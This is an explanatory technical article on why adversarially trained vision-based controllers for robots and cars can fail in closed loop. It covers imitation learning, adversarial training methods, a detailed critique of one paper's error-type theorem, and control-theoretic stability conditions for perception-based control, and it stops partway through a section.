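# How adversarially trained vision-based controllers fail in closed loop

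## Vision-based controllers, feedback and adversarial training

A vision-based controller is a program that turns camera images into commands for a machine, such as a steering angle for a car, a movement for a robot arm or a switch between operating modes. It usually relies mainly on a neural network. A well-documented weakness of neural networks is that a change to an image too slight for a person to notice can reverse the network's output. Adversarial training, which is among the most common defences, trains the network on images that an algorithm has altered to cause the largest error it can find. This makes attacks harder but usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) reported that their robot worked best overall with networks that had not been trained this way. Researchers have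 since studied whether the same is true of larger networks, other machines and other forms of training.

### Learning control from demonstrations

The most direct way to obtain a controller is to have a network copy someone. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, recorded up to 80 hours of driving by an automated expert in a simulated town. Each record held a camera image, a navigation command such as "left", and the expert's steering angle. Training then adjusted the network's weights θ to make its own steering angles match the expert's on average:

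$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here x_i is the input, y_i is the expert's action, f_θ(x_i) is the network's action, and L measures the gap between the two actions, most often as the squared difference. This is standard training, which is also used for image classifiers. Roboticists call it behaviour cloning when the labels are an expert's actions.

In other designs, the network does only part of the job. It may estimate the machine's state, such as its distance from the lane centre, and a fixed formula then converts the estimate into a command. Or it may only classify images. On the robot of Lechner and colleagues, one network sorts camera images into three gestures, and the result switches the robot on or off.

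### Errors that feed back

The objective above treats the images as independent draws from one fixed source. That is reasonable for classifying photographs, since a mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next. But when a controller makes a mistake, it changes where the machine goes and therefore what the next image shows. A system with this kind of feedback is called a closed loop. An offline test omits the feedback because it only replays recorded images and compares the network's outputs with the recorded actions.

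A loop with a single number as its state is enough to show the difference. Let x(t) be a machine's distance from its intended line at step t, in metres, and u(t) the correction:

$$x(t+1) = 1.1\,x(t) + u(t), \qquad u(t) = -0.6\,\hat{x}(t)$$

where x̂(t) is the distance that the camera system reports. Without any correction the distance grows by 10% a step, so a machine that starts 1 m off the line is 2.6 m off after ten steps. With perfect perception, x̂ equals x and the two terms combine to 0.5x(t). The distance then halves at every step and is about 1 mm after ten.

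A perception network that reports zero for every image is useless for control but can still get an excellent offline score. If a skilled operator recorded the test images and never strayed more than 1 cm from the line, the network's error on that recording never exceeds 1 cm. In closed loop, the network never issues a correction, and an initial deviation of 1 cm grows past 1 m after 49 steps. A network with the same 1 cm error at every position would have kept the machine close to the line. Testing on the recording can't distinguish the two networks because it contains no images taken far from the line.

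*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound, from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell, on the expected number of mistakes made by controllers that choose from a finite set of actions. If the network disagrees with the expert on a fraction p of the states that the expert visits, the expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow as T²p, whereas independent mistakes would give only Tp. For one disagreement in 10,000 states and a run of 100 steps, that is 1 expected mistake instead of 0.01. The extra factor of T arises because one early mistake can put the controller in unfamiliar states for the rest of the run.

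In their experiment with a racing game, a simple linear controller steered a kart using a shrunken version of the screen image. Training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls from the track, because the laps were nearly identical and did not show the controller how to recover. They solved this with a procedure they named DAgger, for dataset aggregation. In each round, the controller drives, the expert labels the resulting images, and the controller is retrained with those images added to the training data. After 15 rounds, the kart stopped falling off the track.

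In the worst case, an imitator's errors grow faster when its actions are continuous, like steering angles and joint movements, than when they are discrete. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, for some control problems, any smooth, deterministic imitator trained only on recordings makes larger errors in operation than on the recordings, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even when the machine damps out disturbances by itself. In a simulation of one such machine, sending no command worked better than every learned policy they tested. However, the theorem concerns systems designed to be hard, and the paper also shows that sufficiently varied demonstrations limit the growth in errors.

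A driving network's steering error on recorded images can be a poor guide to how well it drives. Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 models and compared each one's squared steering error on recorded images with the share of trips it completed in a simulator. Among the better half of the models, the correlation had an absolute value of only 0.39. It rose to 0.77 when the test images included views from side-facing cameras, presumably because these resemble the view from a car that has drifted. Two of the networks had similar prediction error, yet one crashed in every trial, typically at a turn, while the other completed most trips. The researchers suspected that a steady bias in one direction does more harm than errors that cancel out. This is plausible, but a score they designed to capture such bias by adding up errors over time predicted success no better.

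The gap persists in current models. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading driving models on ordinary turns. When the models planned from single recorded frames, 86–95% of their plans for turns passed a strict rule. When the same models drove simulated cars, they passed 9–68% of turns under a looser rule. The two tests used different scenes, so feedback may not explain the whole drop. A cleaner comparison comes from a single simulator, where one model's plans left a 1 m corridor around the human path on 2–3% of junction frames when it planned from the human driver's positions, and on 12% when it planned from positions it had reached by driving itself. These errors occurred without an attacker or adversarial training, and adversarial training adds errors of its own.

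### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an ordinary input plus a small change chosen to make the network's output wrong. For images, the size of the change is usually limited by a perturbation budget ε, the most that any colour value may move. An 8-bit image stores red, green and blue for each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. With ε = 2, a value of 120 may become anything from 118 to 122, a shift of less than 1% of the scale, which people do not see. Lechner and colleagues show a change of this size that makes their robot interpret a stop gesture as a command to start. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that a simple attack on the ImageNet photograph collection produced error rates of about 63–69% for budgets from 2 to 32.

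*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the large effect of small image changes to networks behaving almost linearly. The driving networks in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) take colour images of 160 by 48 pixels, or 23,040 numbers. In a weighted sum of these numbers with weights of equal magnitude, an attack can shift every number by ε in the direction of its weight, so that all the changes add up. This moves the sum about 150 times (the square root of 23,040) as far as a typical change of the same size with random signs, because random changes, such as camera noise, mostly cancel.

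Adversarial training builds the attack into the training objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum, which for a finite set of training images reads:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner maximum is an attack that finds the change δ, within the budget ε, that makes the loss largest. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights to make that loss small. In practice, for each batch of images, the computer attacks the current network and then updates the weights on the altered images. At ε = 0 the formula reduces to standard training.

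Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so training relies on approximations. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, that is, how the loss responds to each colour value, and moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

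One such step finds the exact maximum if the loss is linear in the image. Real losses are nonlinear, so a direction that increases the loss at the start may not increase it halfway through the step. The iterated version, I-FGSM, therefore takes k steps of size ε/k and recomputes the gradient before each. Projected gradient descent (PGD) also takes several steps, usually from a random starting point, but it allows larger steps and after each one moves any value outside the permitted range back to the edge of that range. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, so the steps could add up to 14 and had to be kept within the budget by moving values back to the edge.

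The choice of approximation affects what the network learns. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against FGSM with a large budget overfitted to the narrow family of alterations it produces and had no resistance to PGD. At small budgets the two attacks find similar alterations, so FGSM is a fair substitute. Robot studies often use the faster methods. The gesture network of 2021 was trained against FGSM at ε = 1 and 2, and the driving networks of 2022 were trained against I-FGSM at budgets up to 8.

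The same network scores lower when it is tested with a stronger attack. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially classified 56.1% of test images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. An even stronger attack might lower the figure further, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy.

### Bounds that hold for every permitted input

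Interval bound propagation replaces the search with arithmetic on ranges. Take a layer with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and let an attacker shift each by up to 0.1. The inputs then lie in [0.4, 0.6] and [0.2, 0.4]. The layer computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 0.5)$$

The difference x₁ − x₂ is smallest when x₁ is smallest and x₂ is largest, which gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. Its largest value is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The second unit is smallest when both inputs are smallest and largest when both are largest, which gives 0.1 and 0.5. The max(0, ·) operation never reverses the order of two numbers, so it can be applied to each end separately, and here it changes nothing. If the network's command is y = h₁ − h₂, it must lie between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. For a larger network, the same calculation is repeated layer by layer.

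The true maximum of y is lower than 0.3. For these inputs y simplifies to 0.5 − 2x₂, which never exceeds 0.1. The interval calculation paired the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, although no single input produces both.

Suppose that safety requires y to stay below some limit. If the limit is 0.4, the bound of 0.3 proves that the network is safe. If the limit is 0.2, the network is still safe and no attack can succeed, but the interval bound is too loose to prove it. If the limit is 0, the network is unsafe. The unaltered input gives y = −0.1, which meets this limit, and an attack that varies only x₁ cannot find a violation because y does not depend on x₁ here. But lowering x₂ to 0.2 gives y = 0.1, which breaks the limit. A failed attack therefore rules out violations only at the inputs it tried. A proven bound covers all the allowed inputs, but it may reject networks that are safe.

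Certified training replaces the attack with such a bound, minimising a proven upper limit on the worst-case loss. A loose bound is then a drawback during training too, because the network must satisfy the bound, which is stricter than the requirement itself. Lechner and colleagues note in their 2021 study that the method is hard to scale to large networks. They applied it to a small network that steers by laser distance readings, and used an ordinary attack for the much larger camera network.

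### The trade-off and three ways to fail

Nominal performance is performance when nobody attacks the input. Robust performance is performance within a stated attack budget, either under the worst attack the testers tried or under a proven bound. Researchers first measured the trade-off between the two on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the large network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% nominal accuracy with standard training. With adversarial training at ε = 8, its nominal accuracy fell to 87.3%, and its accuracy under the strongest attack tested was 45.8%. The 2022 study by Lechner and colleagues quotes a similar gap in nominal accuracy, 89% against 96%, for a method that won a 2018 competition. These early figures are useful mainly to show what "robustness-accuracy trade-off" means.

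Part of the explanation is that adversarial training requires more network capacity. A network that must give the same answer everywhere in a box around each image needs a more complicated boundary between classes than one that must only classify the images themselves correctly. In the extreme case, Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against a strong attack assigned every image to the same class, which made them robust because no attack could change their answer. The same networks learned the task under standard training.

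An eight-point loss in accuracy could affect a controller in almost any way, depending on where the errors fall and how the loop responds to them. The mildest outcome is worse ordinary behaviour, where the machine still does its job but swings wider, misreads more gestures or leaves the road more often. In the scalar loop, for example, if the camera system misreads the distance by a constant amount, the machine still settles, but a little to one side of the line.

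When the loop loses stability, the deviation grows from step to step instead of settling. The perception network that always reports zero causes this even though its errors are tiny on every image near the line. Average error is therefore a poor warning of instability, and so is a short trial, because the first steps look normal.

A controller can also become safe but useless. A robot that never drives forward will never drive into an obstacle, and this is easy to prove. The most strictly certified controller of Lechner and colleagues was guaranteed not to drive forward into a nearby object, but it failed all seven of their navigation scenarios. The controller with standard training passed all seven, although an attack could steer it into an object. A test that counted only violations of the guarantee would have ranked the certified controller higher.

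## What the theory of error types proves

Two networks with the same accuracy can make their mistakes on very different inputs. In 2021, Lechner and colleagues tried to prove which inputs adversarially trained networks get wrong. They sorted errors into three types, extended adversarial training to cover safety rules, and derived a theorem about the resulting errors. The definitions are useful once amended, but the theorem supports much less than the paper concludes from it. Its proof has gaps. Some are easy to close, but even the repaired theorem doesn't cover ordinary adversarial training.

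The formulas below follow the preprint that Lechner and colleagues posted in March 2021. The version published later that year at ICRA, a robotics conference, may correct some of the preprint's slips.

### Transient, systematic and conditional errors

All three definitions use a threshold η, above which the loss L counts as an error. They also use a set 𝔻 of input-label pairs that the controller can encounter. This set is finite because sensors and motors have finite precision.

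A transient error is a pair (x′, y′) that the network gets wrong although it handles all close neighbours well:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x'), y'\big) > \eta \quad\text{and}\quad L\big(f_\theta(\tilde x), \tilde y\big) < \eta \;\;\text{for all } (\tilde x, \tilde y) \text{ with } 0 < \|\tilde x - x'\| \le \varepsilon$$

Here ε is the radius of a neighbourhood and need not equal the attack budget. The definition of "transient" concerns only the distance between inputs, not time. Two successive camera frames may differ by more than ε because of noise or movement, and a machine that keeps returning to the same place may receive the faulty image repeatedly.

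A network has a systematic error if its loss is above η for every pair in 𝔻. A network that always steers 2° too far to the left has one, if η is small enough. The definition is strict, since a single pair in 𝔻 with a loss of η or less rules out a systematic error.

A conditional error is a region 𝒟 of the data in which the average loss exceeds η, while the average over the remaining data stays below η:

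$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big] > \eta \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathbb D\setminus\mathcal D}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big] < \eta$$

A network that drives well by day and badly at night would have a conditional error. But the definition allows any subset of the data to serve as the region 𝒟. If a network's loss is above η on some inputs and below η on all others, choosing the high-loss inputs as 𝒟 automatically satisfies both conditions. Almost every imperfect network therefore has a conditional error, however it was trained. The term is informative only when the region is specified in advance, such as "images taken at night".

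*Learning Verifiable Representations*, Lechner's doctoral thesis (2022), revised the definitions. A transient error may now have some width, because the well-handled neighbours only need to lie between an inner and an outer distance from the faulty input. Systematic error became the average loss divided by the largest loss. This ratio is 1 when the error is the same everywhere and close to 0 when a few inputs account for nearly all of it. It describes only how evenly the error is spread, so constant biases of 1 mm and 1 m both score 1. The definition of a conditional error kept its form, so one can still choose the region afterwards.

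### Safety-domain training

Adversarial training protects a small box around each training image, but many safety rules cover far larger sets of inputs. For example, the robot's laser-guided network must not command forward motion when an object is within 20 cm of the robot's front, across a wide range of readings in the rest of the scan.

Safety-domain training lets a designer specify k sets of inputs, D₁ to D_k, each with a label z_j for the required output. It adds a second term S to the loss R of standard training and minimises

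$$R(\theta) + \lambda\,S(\theta), \qquad\text{where}\quad S(\theta) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j(\theta) \quad\text{and}\quad w_j(\theta) = \max_{x\in D_j} L\big(f_\theta(x),\, z_j\big)$$

R is the average loss on the ordinary training samples. S is the average, over all the domains, of w_j, the worst loss in domain j. The weight λ sets how much S counts relative to R, and λ = 0 gives standard training. Suppose a change to the network lowers S by 0.3 and raises R by 0.1. With λ = 1, the total loss R + λS falls by 0.2, so training pushes the network towards the change. With λ = 0.1, the total rises by 0.07, so training pushes the network away from it.

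As in adversarial training, either an attack or a proven upper bound can supply the maximum, but only the bound gives a guarantee. Algorithm 1 in the paper repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of ordinary samples and compute the gradient of their average loss.
2. Draw a batch of safety domains, compute the gradient of their average worst-case loss, multiply it by λ and add it to the gradient from the ordinary samples.
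3. Move the network's weights a small step against the combined gradient.
4. Compute the largest loss over all k domains, called the safety bound.

The training loop continues while the number of rounds is below i_min *and* the safety bound is above a threshold δ. Lechner and colleagues describe i_min as the minimum number of training epochs, but joining the conditions with "and" makes it the maximum. With i_min = 100 and δ = 0.1, the loop stops after 100 rounds even if the safety bound is still 0.5, and the algorithm returns a network without the promised guarantee. The loop can also stop after a single round if the bound is already at or below δ.

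Replacing "and" with "or" fixes both faults. The loop then runs for at least i_min rounds and ends only once the bound has reached δ, although it may run forever if the network can't satisfy the rules. "Or" was evidently intended, since Lechner's thesis describes training until the bound over all domains falls below the threshold. The algorithm printed in the thesis still has "and".

### Theorem 1 and its proof

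Theorem 1 concerns a network trained with Algorithm 1. Let E_in be its expected loss on inputs that fall inside some safety domain, and E_out its expected loss on all other inputs. The claim is

$$E_{\text{in}} \le E_{\text{out}}$$

The proof assumes that the ordinary training loss R is no larger than the expected loss on new data, which is usually true because networks tend to do best on the data they trained on. It also assumes that the domains' labels agree with the correct labels, and that R + λS is at least δ. This last condition excludes tasks so easy that the network fits everything almost perfectly.

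The argument for inputs inside the domains is short. The loss at any such input is at most the worst loss in its domain, which is at most the safety bound, which is at most δ. Therefore E_in ≤ δ. For inputs outside the domains, the proof asserts

$$E_{\text{out}} \ge R \ge \delta$$

and the theorem follows.

The inside half is sound if training really ended with a proven bound of at most δ and if each domain has one correct label. The robot's laser network did not meet the second condition, because its safety label permitted both staying put and any backward movement. A network that reverses when it should stay put satisfies the safety rule but still gives the wrong command, so its loss against the correct label can exceed δ.

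The theorem is false as printed. The proof of its outside half requires R ≥ δ, but the stated assumption is only R + λS ≥ δ, which a large S can satisfy even when R is small. Take δ = 0.1 and λ = 1, and let half of all inputs lie inside the domains, both in training and in use. Suppose the best network available has a loss of 0.08 at every input inside the domains and 0.02 at every input outside. Then R = 0.05 and S = 0.08, so R + λS = 0.13, which exceeds δ, and the safety bound of 0.08 is below δ. Every stated assumption holds, yet the expected loss is four times as high inside the domains as outside, contrary to the theorem.

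Assuming R ≥ δ repairs it. The same change also closes a smaller gap, which is that the generalisation assumption compares R with the expected loss over *all* inputs, while the proof uses it for the inputs outside the domains. If a share p of inputs lies inside, with p strictly between 0 and 1, then

$$p\,E_{\text{in}} + (1-p)\,E_{\text{out}} \;\ge\; R \;\ge\; \delta$$

Since E_in is at most δ, this weighted average can reach δ only if E_out is at least δ, so E_in ≤ δ ≤ E_out.

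The repaired assumption is demanding, however, because it requires the network's average loss on ordinary training data to be at least as large as the worst loss that the threshold allows anywhere in the domains. This is plausible under very strict safety rules, since the robot's laser network classified only 57.3% of its training samples correctly at the strictest level. At the mildest level it classified 99.7% correctly, so its ordinary loss was probably small. Lechner and colleagues report neither δ nor the losses, so it is unclear whether the repaired theorem applies to any network they built.

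### Comparison with standard training

Theorem 1 compares two groups of inputs to the same network, so it does not establish the claim in its title, that safety-domain training tends to cause conditional errors. Establishing that would require comparing the network with one trained without the safety domains.

For example, let δ = 0.1, and suppose half of the inputs lie inside the domains. Suppose also that standard training gives an average loss of 0.05 inside and 0.15 outside, but the loss on a few rare inputs inside is far above δ. Safety-domain training removes these large losses and leaves an average of 0.08 inside and 0.15 outside. The repaired theorem applies to the new network, since its ordinary loss is 0.115, which is above δ. But the loss was already higher outside than inside under standard training, and the safety rule did not change the loss outside.

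A weaker comparison does hold, and its proof takes two lines, though it isn't in the paper. Suppose that standard training finds the lowest possible R and safety-domain training the lowest possible R + λS. Then

$$0 \;\le\; R_{\text{safe}} - R_{\text{std}} \;\le\; \lambda\,\big(S_{\text{std}} - S_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

The left inequality holds because no network has a lower R than the standard one. The right inequality holds because no network has a lower total than the safety-trained one. Safety-domain training therefore cannot improve the average loss on ordinary training data, and it raises that loss by at most λ times the reduction in average worst-case loss. The inequalities don't show which inputs get worse or how the network performs on new data, and real training only approximates the two minima.

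The proof of Theorem 1 also does not cover adversarial training, although Lechner and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that adversarial training is a special case of safety-domain training. They make each domain the box of radius ε around a training image, give the box that image's label, and leave the set of ordinary training samples empty. The remaining objective is λ times the adversarial one, so the same parameters minimize both. But without ordinary training samples there is no R, and the proof requires R to be at least δ.

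Keeping the ordinary samples alongside the boxes does not help, because every training image lies in its own box. If the worst loss in each box is at most δ, then the loss on every training image is at most δ, and so is the average loss R. The theorem also requires R ≥ δ, so both conditions hold only if every training image has a loss of exactly δ, which will practically never happen. The repaired theorem is therefore of no use for adversarial training, even for variants that combine an ordinary and an adversarial term.

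One could instead assume that the expected loss on *new* data is at least δ, which is reasonable for a network that performs poorly on new images. The weighted-average argument then works again and shows that the network does worse outside the boxes than inside them. But this assumption reduces the theorem to the observation that a network performs better near its training images than elsewhere, which is also true of many networks with standard training.

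### Where the new errors should lie

According to Implication 1, the new errors that appear after adding a safety rule tend to occur near the boundaries of the safety domains, so a designer can focus tests there. For the rule about objects within 20 cm, this would mean errors with objects at 25 cm rather than at 2 m.

The printed formula has its inequality reversed. It places every input where safety-domain training has increased the expected loss at least K away from all points of all domains, for some K > 0. The accompanying argument contains the same reversal. It assumes locality, which means that the network's performance on one sample does not depend on its performance on another sample more than K away, but then applies this independence to inputs less than K away.

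With the direction corrected, the reasoning runs as follows. Suppose that an input is more than K away from every domain. Then the domains do not affect the loss there, and retraining without them leaves the expected loss unchanged. An input where the loss did rise must therefore be within K of some domain:

$$\|x - \tilde x\| \le K \quad\text{for at least one } \tilde x \text{ in at least one } D_i$$

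Reversing the inequality is not enough to correct the printed formula, because its "for all" would then require the input to be close to every point of every domain at once.

Lechner and colleagues infer from Theorem 1 that the affected inputs lie outside the domains. This does not follow, because the theorem concerns averages and the loss can still increase at individual inputs inside the domains. In the comparison above, the average loss inside rose from 0.05 to 0.08 while the loss outside stayed the same. The corrected result has to read "inside a domain or within K of one".

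The locality assumption also needs replacing. In the paper it means that knowing the loss at one sample does not change the expected loss at a distant one. If training involves no randomness, it always produces the same network from the same data, so each loss is a fixed number and knowing one never changes the expectation of another. The assumption then holds for every K, even if adding a safety domain makes the network worse everywhere. The argument needs a causal assumption instead, that adding or removing a domain has no effect more than K away. The corrected implication follows immediately from this assumption, but does little more than restate it.

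Whether the causal assumption holds depends on the network. All inputs share the same weights, so a small network may have to give up accuracy on inputs far from a rule's domain to satisfy the rule. If K is larger than the whole range of inputs, the claim is trivially true. On the robot, the laser networks with the two milder safety rules failed only while driving forward. Lechner and colleagues count this as evidence that errors occur near the boundary. The result is suggestive, but they did not measure distances to the domains.

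### From conditional errors to the other two types

A camera network with plain adversarial training processes the gestures that switch the robot on and off. Lechner and colleagues expected this network to make transient errors, based on Proposition 2, which states that transient and systematic errors are special cases of conditional error. For a transient error, the region 𝒟 shrinks to one input, which is compared with its close neighbours instead of all remaining data. For a systematic error, 𝒟 is the entire data domain, so no data remain to average over. The average is therefore undefined, and the proposition needs a convention for this case.

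The proposition is acceptable as a remark about definitions. But the paper then concludes that adversarial training can lead to transient and systematic errors, because training tends to cause conditional ones. This does not follow. Every transient or systematic error is conditional, but the conditional errors that training causes could be of other kinds.

Successful training limits both isolated and systematic errors. If the loss is at most δ everywhere in the box around each training image, no box can contain an isolated error larger than δ. A systematic error larger than δ is also impossible, because it would have to include the inputs in the boxes. Both types can still occur where training failed to reach δ, and isolated errors can also occur between the boxes. Experiments are needed to determine how often they do. Lechner and colleagues took the even spread of misread gestures across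 their test scenarios as confirmation of transient errors, but they did not check whether the controller handled the neighbours of each misread image well.

Lechner's thesis keeps safety-domain training and the revised definitions, but the sections that present them don't include Theorem 1 or its implications. He instead bases his expectation of errors on a theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke. In his summary, about n parameters are enough for a network to fit n samples with d features each, but it needs at least n·d to also vary smoothly between them. A network with fewer than n·d parameters that has to resist perturbations must therefore make errors somewhere.

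By this count, today's robot networks are far too small. The largest driving network that Lechner and colleagues tested in 2022 took images of 23,040 numbers each, and its 7.7 million parameters would be enough for about 334 training images. The count probably exaggerates the shortage, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and an image therefore has fewer independent features than numbers. Still, it supports the claim that small networks lose accuracy when made robust better than Theorem 1 does. Like the comparison of R and S above, it doesn't show where the errors will fall.

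### The three errors in the scalar loop

Even a perfect account of where errors lie among the inputs would not settle what the machine does. The scalar loop from the introduction shows why. The calculations that follow are an illustration made for this text, not results from the paper. Let e be the perception error, the reported distance minus the true distance. Substituting x̂ = x + e into the loop gives

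$$x(t+1) = 0.5\,x(t) - 0.6\,e(t)$$

A single misreading of size E shifts the machine by −0.6E, which then halves at every step. If the camera system reports a position 50 cm too far to the right, the machine moves 30 cm too far to the left. Five steps later, less than 1 cm of the shift remains.

This harmless outcome assumes that the misreading happens once, but a transient error is defined by the image, so it recurs whenever that image does. Suppose that all positions within 1 cm of the intended line produce the same image, that the network reads this image as 50 cm to the right, and that it reads every other image perfectly. The machine starts on the line and jumps 30 cm to the left. It then returns step by step until it is within 1 cm of the line, where the network misreads the image again and the machine jumps back to about 31 cm left of the line. The cycle repeats every six steps. This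 one misread image causes a permanent oscillation because the controller steers the machine towards the positions that produce it.

The consequences of an error also depend on what the command does. Lechner gives the example of a car that fails to detect another vehicle in 1 of the 30 frames it processes each second, an error that filtering over time can remove. If a robot arm's controller misclassifies the space below as clear for one frame, the arm may drop a heavy object, which correct classifications in later frames cannot undo.

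A constant bias E is the simplest systematic error. The machine comes to rest where x = 0.5x − 0.6E, which gives an offset of −1.2E, so a bias of 10 cm leaves it 12 cm from the line. An error can also have the same size at every position but opposite signs on the two sides of the line. If the camera system overstates the distance by 10 cm on both sides, the machine overcorrects and ends up jumping between 4 cm left and 4 cm right. If it understates the distance by the same amount, the machine settles 12 cm from the line on whichever side it started. The networks with these three errors have identical losses at every position off the line, and all have a systematic error by the 2021 definition.

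For a conditional error, let the camera system be perfect up to 1 m from the line and report only a tenth of the true distance beyond that. Outside the good region the correction is −0.06x, so

$$x(t+1) = 1.1\,x(t) - 0.06\,x(t) = 1.04\,x(t)$$

and the deviation grows by 4% a step. A machine that starts 99 cm from the line is within 1 mm of it after ten steps. One that starts at 101 cm is about 1.5 m away after ten steps and 7.2 m away after fifty. Conditional errors need not be this serious. If the camera system reported half of the distance in the outer region, the deviation would still shrink there, by 20% a step.

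An offline test could easily rank the network with the conditional error above the one with the constant bias, even though only the former can lose control of the machine. If 1% of the recorded images come from positions spread evenly between 1 and 2 m from the line and the rest from closer in, the network with the conditional error has an average absolute error of 1.35 cm, compared with 10 cm for the network with the constant bias.

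Errors of different types can also combine. If the network with the faulty outer region makes a single misreading of 1.6 m while the machine is exactly on the line, the machine shifts by 96 cm and recovers. A misreading of 1.7 m shifts it by 102 cm, just into the region where the camera system's readings are too small, and it never returns to the line.

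## What control theory requires of a vision system

Control engineers have long been able to prove that a loop stays stable despite errors in its sensors. Their proofs treat each reading as the true value plus noise, and each method makes a different assumption about the noise. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control assumes the noise is normally distributed and minimises the average of squared deviations and squared commands. H-infinity control limits how strongly the loop amplifies the worst disturbance of a given total energy. L1 control limits the largest deviation, given a bound on the largest error.

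For the scalar loop from the introduction, a bound on the largest perception error is enough to limit how far the machine moves from the line. If the machine starts on the line and no error exceeds E in size, the worst case is a constant bias of E, which leaves the machine 1.2E from the line. The factor 1.2 is the loop's gain from perception error to state.

The maker of a laser rangefinder can usually state a maximum error for its whole range. A camera network's error depends on the image, which changes with the machine's position. If the network is accurate only near the line, the machine has to stay near the line to keep the error small, and it can stay there only while the error is small.

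### The contraction condition

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, found conditions under which this circular argument is sound. They consider a machine with known linear dynamics and a camera whose image depends only on the machine's state. A trained network estimates part of the state, such as the position, and a linear controller acts on the estimates. Three numbers describe the vision system:

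- R₀ is the largest perception error on the training images.
- S is a slope. At a distance s from a training state, the perception error differs from the error at that training state by at most S·s.
- r is the distance from the training states up to which this slope bound holds.

Two more describe the loop. G is the gain from perception error to state, 1.2 in the scalar loop. D is how far the machine would stray from the training states if its perception were perfect. Now let E be the largest perception error during a run and X the machine's largest distance from the training states. Then

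$$E \le R_0 + S\,X \qquad\text{and}\qquad X \le D + G\,E$$

Substituting one into the other gives X ≤ D + GR₀ + GS·X. If GS is below 1, the combined map is a contraction, which means that an error shrinks each time its effect travels around the loop, and X has a finite bound. This bound must not exceed r, because the slope S is only valid up to that distance. Rearranging gives the theorem. If

$$G \;\le\; \frac{1 - D/r}{S + R_0/r}$$

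and GS < 1, then

$$X \le \frac{D + G R_0}{1 - GS} \le r \qquad\text{and}\qquad E \le \frac{R_0 + S D}{1 - GS}$$

The December 2019 version states the bound on E with D where its proof gives SD. This only loosens the bound when S is at most 1, but makes it too small when S is larger. The proof also applies the slope bound before showing that the machine stays within r. An induction over time steps fixes this, because each state depends only on earlier errors.

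Suppose all training images for the scalar loop are taken on the line, and the machine starts 10 cm off it. With r = 1 m, S = 0.5 and R₀ = 2 cm, the right-hand side of the condition is 0.9/0.52, or 1.73. The gain of 1.2 is smaller, so the perception error is guaranteed never to exceed 17.5 cm, and the machine never to stray more than 31 cm from the line. With S = 0.8, the right-hand side falls to 1.10, below the gain, and the guarantee no longer holds.

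In the ideal case where R₀ and D are zero, the condition reduces to S < 1/1.2 = 5/6, so the error must grow by less than about 83 cm per metre of deviation. This limit explains the conditional error in the scalar loop. If the camera system reports a tenth of the true distance, the slope is 0.9 and the deviation grows, but if it reports half, the slope is 0.5 and the machine recovers.

The limit is also exact when the vision system understates the distance. If it reports a sixth of the true distance, its error has a slope of 5/6 and the machine stays wherever it is, since 1.1 − 0.6/6 = 1. Dean and colleagues prove that the same holds for a class of loops: some error function with a slope of 1/G destroys stability, so nobody can relax the condition without knowing more about the errors. Errors with the opposite sign can be harmless. If the system overstates the distance by 5/6, the machine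 returns to the line in a single step. Because the theorem covers every error function with slope S, some networks that fail its condition would still work.

An engineer can meet the condition by improving the vision system or by redesigning the controller to lower G, though a redesign can lower G only so far. In the scalar loop, replacing the factor 0.6 with 1.1 lowers G from 1.2 to 1.1, the lowest value any factor gives.

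Dean and colleagues tested the redesign in simulation, with images of a white circle on a black background and with dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA. In both cases, the controlled object moved like a simple mass rather than a real car. The controllers designed with the condition kept the system close to the training data, while ordinary LQG and L1 controllers drove it away from the data until perception failed. Both groups of controllers used the same vision systems, which had no adversarial training, so the improvement came entirely from the controller.

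Estimating S takes a lot of data. Dean and colleagues sample images on a grid around each training state, take the steepest slope they observe and add a margin. With a grid spacing of a hundredth of r, their formula gives 10,000 images per training state if the state has two numbers and 100 million if it has four. The count doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but the method assumes that only the machine's state changes the image, which wouldn't hold if it rained or a van parked in view.

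### Pixel changes and movement

Adversarial training limits the error on images that differ from a training image by at most ε in each colour value. The theorem requires a limit on how much the error changes when the machine moves, and movement usually changes the image by far more than ε.

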